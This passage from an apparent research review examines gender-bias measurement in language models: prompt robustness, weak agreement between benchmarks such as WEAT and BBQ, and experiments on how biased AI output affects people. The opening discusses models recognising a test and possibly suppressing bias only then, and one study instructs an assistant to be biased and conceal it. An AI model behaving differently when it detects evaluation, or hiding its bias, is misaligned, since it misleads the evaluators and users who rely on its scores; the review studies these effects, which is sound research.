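A remark in a model's reasoning such as "this looks like an implicit bias test" would show that the model recognises the word test, but not whether recognition changes its answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that such remarks have little effect on behaviour, and that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition is also difficult to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that questions that reveal it well in one model can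 work hardly better than chance in another.

For Claude, suppression is therefore the best-supported explanation, but its trigger is unknown. A useful experiment would run the word test and an ordinary request for study advice, each with reasoning on and off. If reasoning reduced bias only in the word test, the trigger would more likely be the model's recognition of the test. If reasoning reduced bias in both, users would benefit regardless of what the model had recognised.

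### What to vary and disclose

A sound report gives the average score and the spread of scores across conditions, and describes each condition in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

| Detail | What to vary | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several prompts with the same meaning, some of which don't look like tests | Every prompt in full |
| Order | The order of words and answer options | How the researchers chose the orders |
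| Sampling | Repeated runs and, if possible, temperature | Temperature, number of runs, refusals and discarded answers |
| Model version | More than one version, for claims about a model family | The exact dated version and the dates of testing |
| Reasoning mode | On and off in the same model | The setting and the amount of reasoning allowed |

Temperature affects some models' scores much more than others'. In the study by Basu and Chakraborty, raising it from 0 to 1 lowered Grok 4.1's rate of stereotyped choices from 78% to 67%, but changed the rate by less than one percentage point for most of the other models. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, and that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, so reports should include the test date.

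These checks need few prompts when the test is short. Ten wordings of the gender-science word test, each with five random word orders and two reasoning modes, take 100 prompts per model. Running every prompt twice brings the total to 200 and gives a baseline for how much results vary between identical runs.

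## Whether measures agree with each other and predict behaviour in use

A bias score can stay nearly the same when the prompt is reworded and still fail to predict what the model does in another task. Researchers check this by correlating two measures, either across many models or across many occupations within one model. Several studies found little or no agreement between bias tests and more realistic tasks, while one found correlations above 0.9. The results depend heavily on what each study correlated.

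### Word vectors and the programs built on them

Before chatbots, developers used word vectors as components of other programs, and many researchers assumed that less biased vectors would make fairer programs. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in English and Spanish. They trained word vectors, deliberately made them more or less biased, and used each version to build a program that flags abusive tweets or, in English only, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias in the vectors with the WEAT, including its tests on mathematics and science. They measured bias in the programs as a gap in accuracy between groups, such as more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does.

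The pronoun program showed a moderate positive correlation when it used word2vec vectors and none when it used fastText vectors. For English tweets there was no overall relationship. The WEAT score rose as one kind of error gap widened when the researchers had altered finished vectors, but fell as that gap widened when they had altered the training text.

The result for tweets isn't very surprising, since there is no obvious reason why the distance between "algebra" and "brother" should affect how well a program spots abuse of women. The pronoun task, which also concerns gender and work, is closer in content and produced the clearest correlation. The study is strong evidence against using the WEAT as a general measure of gender bias, but weaker evidence that it fails for closely related tasks.

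Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, showed that agreement between bias measures can depend heavily on the test sentences. They compared bias in programs that guess a person's occupation from a biography with how easily gender can be read from the programs' internal representations. When both measures used the biographies, one accounted for 57% of the variation in the other ($r^2 = 0.567$). They then recomputed the internal measure on WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations and pronouns, using the same programs and formula, and $r^2$ fell to 0.025.

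Orgad and Belinkov conclude that researchers should compute the internal measure on data close to the task. A less favourable reading is that the 57% came partly from quirks of the shared biographies and would not have held for other biographies either.

The measure of bias in the task was no more stable. Orgad and Belinkov looked at precision, which for nurses is the share of "nurse" guesses that are right. In the original test set, the more women an occupation had, the more precision favoured women, with a correlation of 0.71. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation was −0.89. Over 90% of the nurses in the biographies are women, so a program that guesses "nurse" too often for women will still usually be right, and its mistakes only show up when the numbers are equal. So when two measures disagree, the realistic one is not automatically more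 trustworthy.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared many measures designed for BERT and similar models, which came after word vectors and before chatbots. Many of the measures were incompatible with each other. Scores depended heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and how researchers extracted a vector for each word. Delobelle and colleagues advise against measures based on such vectors and recommend testing applications directly.

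### Standard tests against bedtime stories

With chatbots, researchers could compare bias test results with bias in the kind of text people ask for. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether the model that scores as least biased on a standard test is also the least biased in realistic writing. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

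Each model wrote three kinds of text about people in 40 occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, an accountant; a persona, which is a short sketch of a fictional user that product designers work with; and a paragraph with many pronouns for people learning English. The researchers repeated each prompt 30 or 64 times, depending on the model family, and used the pronouns to decide whether the text was about a man or a woman.

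They scored the results with three metrics:

$$\text{skew} = \text{mean}(p_m - p_f)$$

$$\text{neutrality} = \text{mean}\,\lvert p_m - p_f \rvert$$

$$\text{stereotype} = \text{mean}(p_s - p_a)$$

For each occupation, $p_m$ and $p_f$ are the shares of texts about men and women, while $p_s$ and $p_a$ are the shares that fit and contradict the occupation's gender stereotype. The mean covers all occupations. Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of carpenters men. Its skew is 0, because the two occupations cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. Despite the name, a higher neutrality score means less neutral output. If the model instead makes 70% of nurses and 70% of carpenters women, its skew is −0.4, its neutrality score is 0.4 and its stereotype score is 0.

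The standard tests used the same formulas on much shorter prompts. For skew and neutrality, the researchers gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male or female. For the stereotype metric, they used WinoBias, in which the model has to identify who a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". The score is the probability of the right answer when the pronoun fits the stereotype, minus the probability when it doesn't.

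Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three standard tests. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons: neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Lum and colleagues report a similar pattern for Flan-PaLM but give no count.

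Nine comparisons of the same three models are weak evidence. Even if the comparisons were independent, a test that found the best model half the time would have about a 9% chance of finding it in two or fewer of the nine. Counting only whether the test found the best model also ignores how close the models were. All seven models are now old, and a correlation across dozens of current ones would be much more informative.

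The standard tests differ from the writing tasks in more than realism. The meaning of the WinoBias sentence makes clear that whether the pronoun is male or female, it refers to the physician, so a model that understands the sentence gets a perfect score of 0. That model could still make every carpenter in its stories a man. The other two scores compare probabilities that are probably both tiny, because "accountant is" is rarely followed by "he" or "masculine".

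The writing tasks didn't agree with each other either. A model's bias in bedtime stories poorly predicted its bias in personas. Replacing a standard test with a realistic one therefore gives a better measure of bias in that use, but not of bias in general. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own test. They concede that they wrote the prompts themselves, without systematically reviewing how people phrase such requests, and call for more public data on real use.

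### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

The larger sample comes from Desai and colleagues (September 2026), who collected the answers of 53 models to 56 benchmarks (standard sets of questions with a scoring rule), 39 on safety topics such as bias and 17 on abilities such as reasoning. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models hardly differed from the average one, and four more on which scores depended more on the format of an answer than on whether it was correct. For every pair of remaining benchmarks, they computed the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

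Benchmarks for the same ability tended to rank the models alike. Benchmarks for the same safety topic agreed much less, with correlations 0.29 lower on average, and some pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap was larger (0.38) among models released since October 2024, so older models don't explain it.

Desai and colleagues found that models' gender and race scores on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than their gender scores on different benchmarks. The average difference between the correlations was 0.72. If "gender bias" is a single thing, a model's gender rank should be similar across benchmarks, and closer to its gender rank on another benchmark than to its race rank on the same one. Instead, a model's race score on BBQ predicts its BBQ gender score better than its gender score on any other benchmark does.

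Shared question formats and scoring rules may produce most of the agreement between the two scores. A model's general caution about social groups may also affect both. But that caution should also make scores agree across benchmarks, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

The system prompt for one test may have lowered the overall agreement among the bias benchmarks. The test provides two of the eight bias scores and measures whether models treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. The prompt listed in the appendix tells the model to answer as if nobody had revealed any protected characteristics, and a model that followed this instruction could hardly treat groups differently. The comparison of gender and race isn't affected, because this test has no separate scores for the two.

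### What BBQ accuracy measures

Half of BBQ's questions, like the one about Maria and John at the gym, leave out the information needed to tell who fits the description. The other half include it. Companies usually publish the accuracy, which is the share of right answers across both halves. A separate bias score measures whether the answers lean towards the stereotype.

Desai and colleagues found that the correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Among the newer half of the models, the difference was 0.18. These differences aren't large, and they may arise partly because good models do well at most things. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate reasoning from general ability. Whichever explains the difference, a better BBQ score may reflect a more capable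 model instead of a fairer one.

A model that answers nearly every BBQ question correctly can't be giving many stereotyped answers to those questions, but it may still be biased outside BBQ.

DecodingTrust's fairness test gives a model a person's attributes, such as gender, race, age and education, and has it predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test counts a difference between the predictions for men and women as bias, so a model that has more accurate information about real pay gaps may score as more biased. Consistent with this, scores on the test correlated more with scores on knowledge benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

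These findings matter because BBQ is often the only bias figure that a company publishes. Anthropic pointed to an improvement on it between Claude 1 and Claude 2 back in 2023. Desai and colleagues list eleven model releases from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Release | Bias benchmarks reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | BBQ accuracy only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | BBQ accuracy and one other |
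| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | BBQ accuracy only |
| Eight others, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 | None from the study's sample |

The companies behind the other eight may have used tests outside the sample. The list also predates the current flagship models. Still, a customer comparing these releases would have had at most one number for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and that number covers gender together with race, religion, age and other traits.

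The large study omits the word and decision tests by Bai and colleagues because their data had no licence, so it can't show whether gender-science associations agree with other measures.

### One model, seven tasks

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) examines how much a model's score changes from task to task. It reports results for seven models on seven tasks, covering nine kinds of bias, including gender, caste, race and social class. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety products.

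Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The researchers treat 0.5 as neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.91 when deciding which of two people should get a role or a resource, but 0.16 when judging which of two sentences, each about a different group, was more plausible. Taken at face value, these scores indicate strong stereotyping in the first task and strong anti-stereotyping in the second.

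The table adds the score that a model would get by choosing at random.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a person for a role or resource | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Say which sentence is more plausible | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 with four options |
| Choose how a story continues | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 | Not defined |
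| Write a short comparison | 0.47 | 0.32 | Not defined |
| Assign two people to two roles | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The neutral point of 0.5 makes sense only for tasks with two options. In the story task, the model chooses among a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation. A model that always picks the neutral one scores 0, which on this scale looks like extreme bias against the stereotype.

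The two headline figures for Haiku also have problems. In the plausibility task, the group that the stereotype disfavours is always in the first sentence, so a model that tends to answer "Sentence 2" would score low for that reason alone. Swapping the sentences would show how much of the 0.16 comes from this. The decision score of 0.91 counts only the prompts that Haiku answered, which were 1,026 of the 2,478 listed in the study. Counting the rest as unstereotyped would lower the score to 0.38. Both figures also pool all nine kinds of bias. For gender alone, Haiku's average score over the seven tasks was 0.455.

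Kumar and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to safety training, which they say makes models avoid stereotypes when a prompt is openly about bias but reproduce them when this is less obvious. Their results fit this explanation poorly. They class both of Haiku's headline tasks as open tests, yet the two scores differ by almost as much as possible. In four of the seven models, the average score was higher on the open tests than on the hidden ones. The study does show that the task can change the score more than the choice of model does.

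The tasks may still agree about which models are worse. Rank correlations calculated from the published scores of the seven models are 0.93 between sentence completion and the short comparisons, and 0.32 between the plausibility task and the comparisons. With only seven models these figures are rough, but they suggest that tests can give very different scores and still rank models similarly.

Some of that agreement may come from the scoring. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers in the last three tasks in the table, and it got the lowest score of all seven models in each of them. It had no such advantage in the other four tasks, which used fixed rules. This could be a coincidence, since the judge agreed well with human raters in a check of 150 answers. A second judge from another company would settle it. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect in reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks.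 Whether two of those benchmarks used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same thing.

### Evidence that stereotypes carry over

The best evidence on the other side comes from an Apple study, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often each model linked the occupation to "he" than to "she", once using the model's next-word probabilities and once using an ordinary multiple-choice prompt.

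The two sets of 40 numbers correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. If a model linked carpenters with "he" before prompting, it still did so afterwards. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added as many as 100 worked examples to the prompt for the smaller Llama, even when the examples went against the stereotype. It was at least 0.97 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

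A high correlation doesn't mean that the bias stayed the same size. In the larger Llama model, the average gap between "he" and "she" fell from 22% to 10% with the multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. The model had kept the order of the occupations and lost more than half of the bias. What remained was mostly in sentences where grammar alone doesn't settle whom the pronoun refers to. The gap was 17% in those sentences and 3% in the others. (The paper's main table prints identical figures for the smaller Llama and for Mistral in the multiple-choice test, surely a copying error, so the size of Mistral's bias there is unknown.)

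When the prompt began with reversed stereotypes, for example that all drummers are women, the correlation turned negative in three of the four models but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. A company that gives its chatbot hidden instructions could therefore weaken or reverse a pattern that outsiders measured in the model without those instructions.

Sivakumar and colleagues present their result as a correction to earlier work such as that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and they are partly right. The older studies compared different kinds of score, such as an angle between vectors and an error rate, which may fail to correlate even if the bias carries over. But the new study compared scores that were too alike. It used the same sentences, occupations and formula for both, and Orgad and Belinkov also found agreement under that condition. People also don't ask chatbots to work out who "she" is in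 a prepared sentence. The study shows that a stereotype survives a change of format, but not that it appears when a model writes a reference letter.

It does add some weight to the idea that associations in a model's output predict its behaviour better than word vectors do. This is plausible because word vectors leave out much of what shapes an answer. Lum and colleagues point out that an association and a task can even be the same measurement. For example, counting how often a model continues "accountant is" with "he" gives, after enough repetitions, the same number as reading off the probability. But direct evidence is scarce. In the study by Bai and colleagues, word pairings predicted GPT-4's decisions better than vectors did, but the vectors came from other models. The standard tests that failed in the study by Lum and colleagues were all based on output, so measuring output is clearly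 not enough for a useful prediction, though it may be necessary.

### How both kinds of result can be true

Lum and colleagues compared models with each other, while Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model. The invented numbers below show why the two comparisons can give different results. Each number is the percentage of men minus the percentage of women.

| Model and task | Nurse | Journalist | Carpenter | Average size |
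|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, test | −60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Model A, stories | −20 | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| Model B, test | −30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Model B, stories | −80 | 0 | 80 | 53 |

Within each model, the test results and the stories have a correlation of 1 across occupations, and the test perfectly predicts which occupations lean male in the stories. But someone who chose model B for its better test score would get far more stereotyped stories than from the other model. Real models learn from similar text, so their order of occupations is probably much the same. How strongly that order shows in a given task depends on later training, the prompt and the amount of other information, all of which vary between models and tasks.

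If this is right, an association test is a reasonable way to find which occupations or subjects to examine more closely in a given model, but a poor way to choose between models or estimate how much bias users will see.

Noise is another possible reason for weak correlations. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ (the correlation of each with a repeat of itself), then the correlation one observes is roughly

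$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Many bias scores shift with wording, so unreliability may explain some of the disagreement in small studies. But it can't explain the gender result of Desai and colleagues, because scores for gender and race from one benchmark could not agree so well if they were mostly noise.

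Two measures also cannot correlate meaningfully if models score almost the same on one of them. In the fill-in-the-blank task by Kumar and colleagues, for example, all seven models scored between 0.989 and 0.996.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns school subjects. The closest is Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' comparison of the WEAT for mathematics and science with bias in tasks involving pronouns and tweets. A direct study would take about 20 subjects and measure how strongly each of several dozen current models associates each subject with men. In separate conversations, the models would then advise students, write stories and draft reference letters, preferably in response to real users' requests. Correlating the associations with bias in these outputs across subjects, within each model, would show whether an association between physics and men, for example, carries over into advice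 about physics. The same correlation across models would show whether a school could use the test to choose a chatbot.

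## Studies of how biased output affects people

Bias tests measure what language models write or decide. A score indicates harm to people only if the model produces the same pattern in ordinary use, people encounter it, it changes their feelings, beliefs, choices or opportunities, and the change is bad for someone. Each of these conditions needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Example: a chatbot that links mathematics with fear |
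|---|---|---|
| The model produces the pattern in use | Real conversations, or prompts close to them | It makes discouraging remarks to pupils who ask for help with algebra |
| A person meets it | Records of who asks what, and how often | Unsure pupils see such remarks every week |
| The person changes | An experiment that decides at random who sees the pattern | Pupils who see the remarks grow more anxious or drop the subject |
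| The change is bad for someone | Data on later outcomes, and a judgement about what is good | A pupil who would have enjoyed engineering can't study it |

Even if every step holds, each one reduces the number of people affected. Suppose 30% of pupils ask a chatbot about mathematics, 10% of those often get discouraging remarks, and the remarks put 5% of that group off an advanced course. With these invented figures, the remarks would put off 0.15% of all pupils, or 1,500 in a country with a million pupils. A study of a few hundred pupils would be too small to detect this effect.

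Little is known about how often people encounter gender bias in chatbots. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) interviewed 25 users, and only two said they had never come across bias in language models, though some participants knew of it only from Reddit or friends. Gender assumptions were the kind reported most often. Interviews can't establish how frequent such bias is, and they miss bias that people don't notice.

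### Mistakes in image search

The most detailed work on how people react concerns image search, not language models. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies software for searching a phone's photos for an object. Sometimes a search for "oven" brings up a picture with no oven in it. The mistake reinforces a stereotype if the picture shows a woman and violates it if the picture shows a man.

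Wang and colleagues began by asking 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or women. About 20 people judged each object. For 13 objects, more than half of them saw a stereotype, such as linking handbags with women or trucks with men. The majority was narrow for ovens, at 12 of 23 people. Nobody saw a stereotype for 18 objects, including keyboards, although earlier research had treated the link between keyboards and men as a stereotype. Participants also disagreed about which stereotypes were harmful and why. Of the reasons they gave for harm, 40% were about excluding people from something (for example, a man who cooks dinner loses respect) and 26% were about pushing people into a role.

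The main experiment tested whether such mistakes affect the people who see them. Each of 600 participants saw a page of eight search results, three of them wrong. The wrong pictures showed women without ovens in one version and men without ovens in another. A neutral version kept the pictures of women but changed the search term to "bowl", which worked because every picture with an oven also had a bowl. A second set of pages replaced ovens and bowls with hair dryers and toothbrushes. Participants then said who uses ovens more, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they feel about women. They also filled in a short questionnaire on sexist attitudes and wrote tags and captions for new pictures. No difference between the versions was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

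How reassuring this is depends on what the experiment could have detected. With $n$ people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of finding a difference of about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations, before any correction for multiple comparisons. With 200 people per version, $d$ is 0.28, and if one analyses ovens and hair dryers separately it is 0.40. Three wrong pictures would hardly shift a lifetime's beliefs that far. The result is evidence against a large immediate effect, but it leaves room for a small one that builds up, and Wang and colleagues themselves recommend long-term studies for that.

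Wang and colleagues cite two earlier image-search experiments in which skewed results slightly changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Another such experiment found an effect for little-known jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet, which would make children a more important group to study than adults.

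The results for feelings were clearer. Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found each kind of mistake. Another 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the mistakes made them feel. The table shows differences in average ratings, with an asterisk where the difference was not significant.

| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
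|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18* |
| 100 people: reinforcing minus violating | 0.28* | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| 300 people: reinforcing minus neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 people: reinforcing minus violating | Near 0* | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently rated stereotype-reinforcing mistakes as the most harmful, by up to about one point. It's less certain that the ratings measure distress. Each participant rated several kinds of mistake, so the purpose of the study was easy to guess. In the smaller experiment, participants rated harm to society almost the same as harm to themselves. They may have been judging how sexist a mistake was more than reporting how it made them feel.

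In the larger experiment, men rated the mistakes that violated stereotypes as worse. The difference came from mistakes involving things people wear, such as lipstick on a man or a tie on a woman. Men rated these mistakes about 0.97 points more harmful than the stereotyped version, and women rated them about 0.2 points more harmful, based on combining the published coefficients. For all other objects, men saw no difference, and women rated the stereotyped mistake 0.49 points more harmful.

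Wang and colleagues suggest that some men felt their masculinity was threatened, or were hostile to transgender people, and that designers should give such reactions less weight. That seems right, but it means designers can't decide which mistakes to fix from ratings alone. Someone has to judge whether the raters had good reasons. Wang and colleagues accept that harm can't be the only guide.

The findings may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot's story about a male physicist contains no mistake, unlike an image search for an oven that returns a picture without one, which is plainly wrong. The bias is in the pattern across hundreds of stories, so a reader who sees one or two has nothing to be offended by.

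### What students carried into their essays

*Contaminated Collaboration*, from June 2026, tested whether people pick up gender bias from a writing assistant. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* had tested this in 2023 with German peer reviews and found no transfer, but its assistant had no measurable bias to pass on. The new study therefore created a biased assistant by giving Llama 3.3 70B hidden instructions to suggest typically male jobs for men and typically female jobs for women, and not to admit doing so. A second version had neutral instructions.

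In a supervised lab, 123 students each wrote a career plan for a fictional student whose profile came in a male and a female version. Forty worked without AI, 41 used a neutral AI assistant and 42 used a biased one. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three prompts, but they wrote the final text themselves. A program calculated each plan's agency score, which is the share of sentences about goals, independence or achievement. The researchers also checked whether more than 60% of American workers in the suggested job share the fictional student's gender.

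The assistant wrote essays alone as well, so its own bias can be kept apart from what the students took over:

| Writer | Agency, men | Agency, women | Gap | Jobs that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant alone | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 35% |
| Biased assistant alone | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 74% |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
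| Students with biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The biased instructions widened the assistant's gap by 0.324 and the students' gap by 0.210, so roughly two thirds of the added bias reached the students' essays. For jobs, the fraction was more than four fifths. Both fractions are rough because each cell had only about 20 essays. Most of the change was in the essays about women. Students with the neutral assistant gave women a typically female job in 15% of essays, compared with 70% for students with the biased assistant.

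According to the abstract, the agency gap was significantly larger with the biased assistant than in both other groups. The published figures clearly support this for the comparison with the neutral assistant. Compared with students who had no AI, the gap was larger by 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.07, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger for the essays about women alone, where agency was significantly lower with the biased assistant than without AI. The paper also suggests that a neutral assistant may reduce students' own stereotypes, but the difference between 39% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

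None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, slightly lower than the neutral group did. *Contaminated Collaboration* takes this as a sign that students can absorb stereotypes without knowing it. The data don't establish that, because the outcome was an essay about a stranger. A student may accept "nurse" to get an assignment done without changing their views about women and careers. However, the paper cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues, often without their noticing, so a change in beliefs is possible.

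The experiment shows that a strongly biased assistant can bias people's writing, but not that ordinary chatbots do. The researchers had to instruct the model to be biased, and with neutral instructions its output had almost no agency gap.

### When people follow a suggestion and when they override it

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories on their phones, 340 of them with a keyboard that suggested the next word. The suggestions followed stereotypes in some stories, for instance by making a doctor "he", and went against them in others. Suggestions that went against stereotypes led to more unstereotyped stories in some scenarios. But people overrode these suggestions far more often than stereotyped ones, and unstereotyped stories did not become the majority in any scenario. A keyboard with balanced suggestions would probably have had even less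 effect.

This suggests that the students accepted the biased career advice partly because it matched what they already expected. They might have been more resistant to an assistant that recommended nursing to men and engineering to women. Baumler and Daumé also cite experiments on recommendations of college majors and careers, where participants preferred gender-biased suggestions to corrected ones. In one experiment, the preference was stronger among women. People who like a suggestion won't necessarily enroll in a course because of it, but they may be less receptive to fairer advice.

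A biased system can have a large effect on people's decisions about others. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw hiring recommendations from an AI that favoured one race. In the most extreme result, they chose the favoured candidates 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose equally across groups. That experiment concerned race rather than gender. The effect also depends on the system. Baumler and Daumé describe a study in which people matched biographies to occupations with help from gender-biased software. With one program, the combined decisions were less biased than those of the people or the software alone, but with a simpler program they were more biased than either.

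Telling people that AI is involved may not protect them from biased output. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, showed 122 Spanish speakers statements about gender from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", mixed with factual ones. The median rating of the biased statements was neutral, 3 out of 5, whether or not participants knew that some of the material came from AI. Because everyone read biased statements, the experiment tests the effect of telling people about the AI and can't show whether reading the statements changes anyone's views.

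### Can a chatbot pass on anxiety about mathematics?

In 2023, Abramski and colleagues published networks of the negative words that language models associated with "math", and warned that exposure to such associations could worsen students' maths anxiety. They compared the models to children, who pick up anxiety from their teachers and parents, but the warning also requires the models to pass the attitude on, as an anxious teacher might. The study tested models, not readers, and GPT-4 was already much less negative than its predecessors. Pupils also rarely ask a chatbot for three words about mathematics, so it is uncertain whether they would see these associations.

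The best-known evidence about teachers comes from *Female teachers' math anxiety affects girls' math achievement* (Beilock, Gunderson and colleagues, 2010), which followed first- and second-grade classes in the United States for a year. The sample was 17 teachers, 52 boys and 65 girls, according to the University of Chicago's *Female teachers can transfer fear of math and undermine girls' math performance*. In autumn, pupils' maths achievement was unrelated to their teacher's maths anxiety. By the end of the year, girls with more anxious teachers had lower maths achievement and were more likely to believe that boys are good at maths and girls at reading. Boys showed no such pattern.

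The lack of a relationship at the start makes it less likely that anxious teachers had weaker classes to begin with. But with only 17 teachers, one or two unusual classrooms could have a large influence. *Elementary school teachers' math anxiety and students' math learning* (2021) repeated the study with 551 first-graders and found lower achievement among both girls and boys, even after accounting for the teachers' own mathematical ability. The effect on achievement therefore has better support than an effect specific to girls, though it seems to be small. Chalkbeat's *When teachers lack confidence in math, their students fall behind* (2026) reports on a study of over 3,000 teachers in Indiana, where an average pupil dropped by about one percentile with an anxious teacher, and girls by somewhat more. Some of those teachers may have lost confidence because their pupils struggled.

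All three studies mainly measure achievement, not anxiety. Teachers may also affect achievement in ways that chatbots don't. NaYoung Hwang, who led the Indiana study, suggests that anxious teachers might spend less time on mathematics, explain it less clearly or make mistakes. A chatbot that lists "boring" as an association for mathematics may still explain fractions well, as often as a pupil wants.

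*How teacher behaviour in student-teacher dyads relates to boys' and girls' mathematics anxiety* looked at pupils' own anxiety. Boys were more anxious with demanding, strict teachers, and girls were more anxious when the teacher was also cold. These are only correlations, but if warmth matters more than the teacher's opinion of the subject, a patient chatbot could reduce anxiety. In a survey of 1,500 students in the United States, England and Wales, 56% said that AI can help to reduce maths anxiety, according to THE Journal's *Survey: Students Say AI Use Can Reduce Math Anxiety* (2025). The survey measured opinions about AI help in general and did not test the effect of a discouraging remark.

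A brief search found no experiment in which a model's negative portrayal of mathematics changed anyone's anxiety or choice of course. In 2025, *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* said it was still unknown how talking to such models might reinforce anxiety. Studies that relate the amount of AI use to anxiety, such as *The Impact of ChatGPT Usage Intensity on Mathematics Anxiety and Problem-Solving Skills* by Ajlouni, AlOmary and colleagues, address a different question. A correlation in those studies could also arise because anxiety leads students to use AI, since *The More Anxious, the More Dependent* found that students with more maths anxiety are more willing to use it.

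A direct test would give some pupils an ordinary chatbot for a school year and others the same chatbot with instructions to avoid discouraging remarks about mathematics. Researchers would measure anxiety before and after, and later record which courses the pupils chose. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 pupils per group, and more if whole classes get the same version. Researchers should read the conversations first, because if the ordinary chatbot hardly ever discourages anyone, the instructions would have almost nothing to prevent.

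### Whether a portrayal can be wrong without an effect

Wang and colleagues object that much of the research assumes that stereotypes in software harm people. One remedy is to speak of harm only when there is evidence of an effect. Researchers' intuitions are unreliable, as the keyboard example showed, and a model contains far more gender associations than anyone could or should remove. Evidence about how they affect people would help to set priorities. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, all eight of the methods they examined for removing gender associations from word vectors would treat "table" and "apple" the same as "homemaker" and "doll".

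The opposing view is that a demeaning portrayal is wrong whether or not it changes anybody. A manager who mocks a colleague behind her back wrongs her even if she never finds out and nobody believes him. Blodgett and colleagues similarly asked researchers to treat representational harm as serious in itself. A practical objection to waiting for proof is that an effect that builds up over years, alongside the influence of television, school and family, may be real but almost impossible to isolate.

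The evidence needed depends on the claim. "This chatbot puts girls off physics" is a prediction about girls, so testing the chatbot alone can't confirm it. Supporting the claim "This chatbot demeans women" requires an argument about what the text says and why it is disrespectful. The finding that 600 people's beliefs didn't change after they looked at pictures of ovens doesn't refute that claim. The warning about maths anxiety, like the claim about physics, is a prediction about how people will be affected, since calling mathematics boring doesn't insult anyone.
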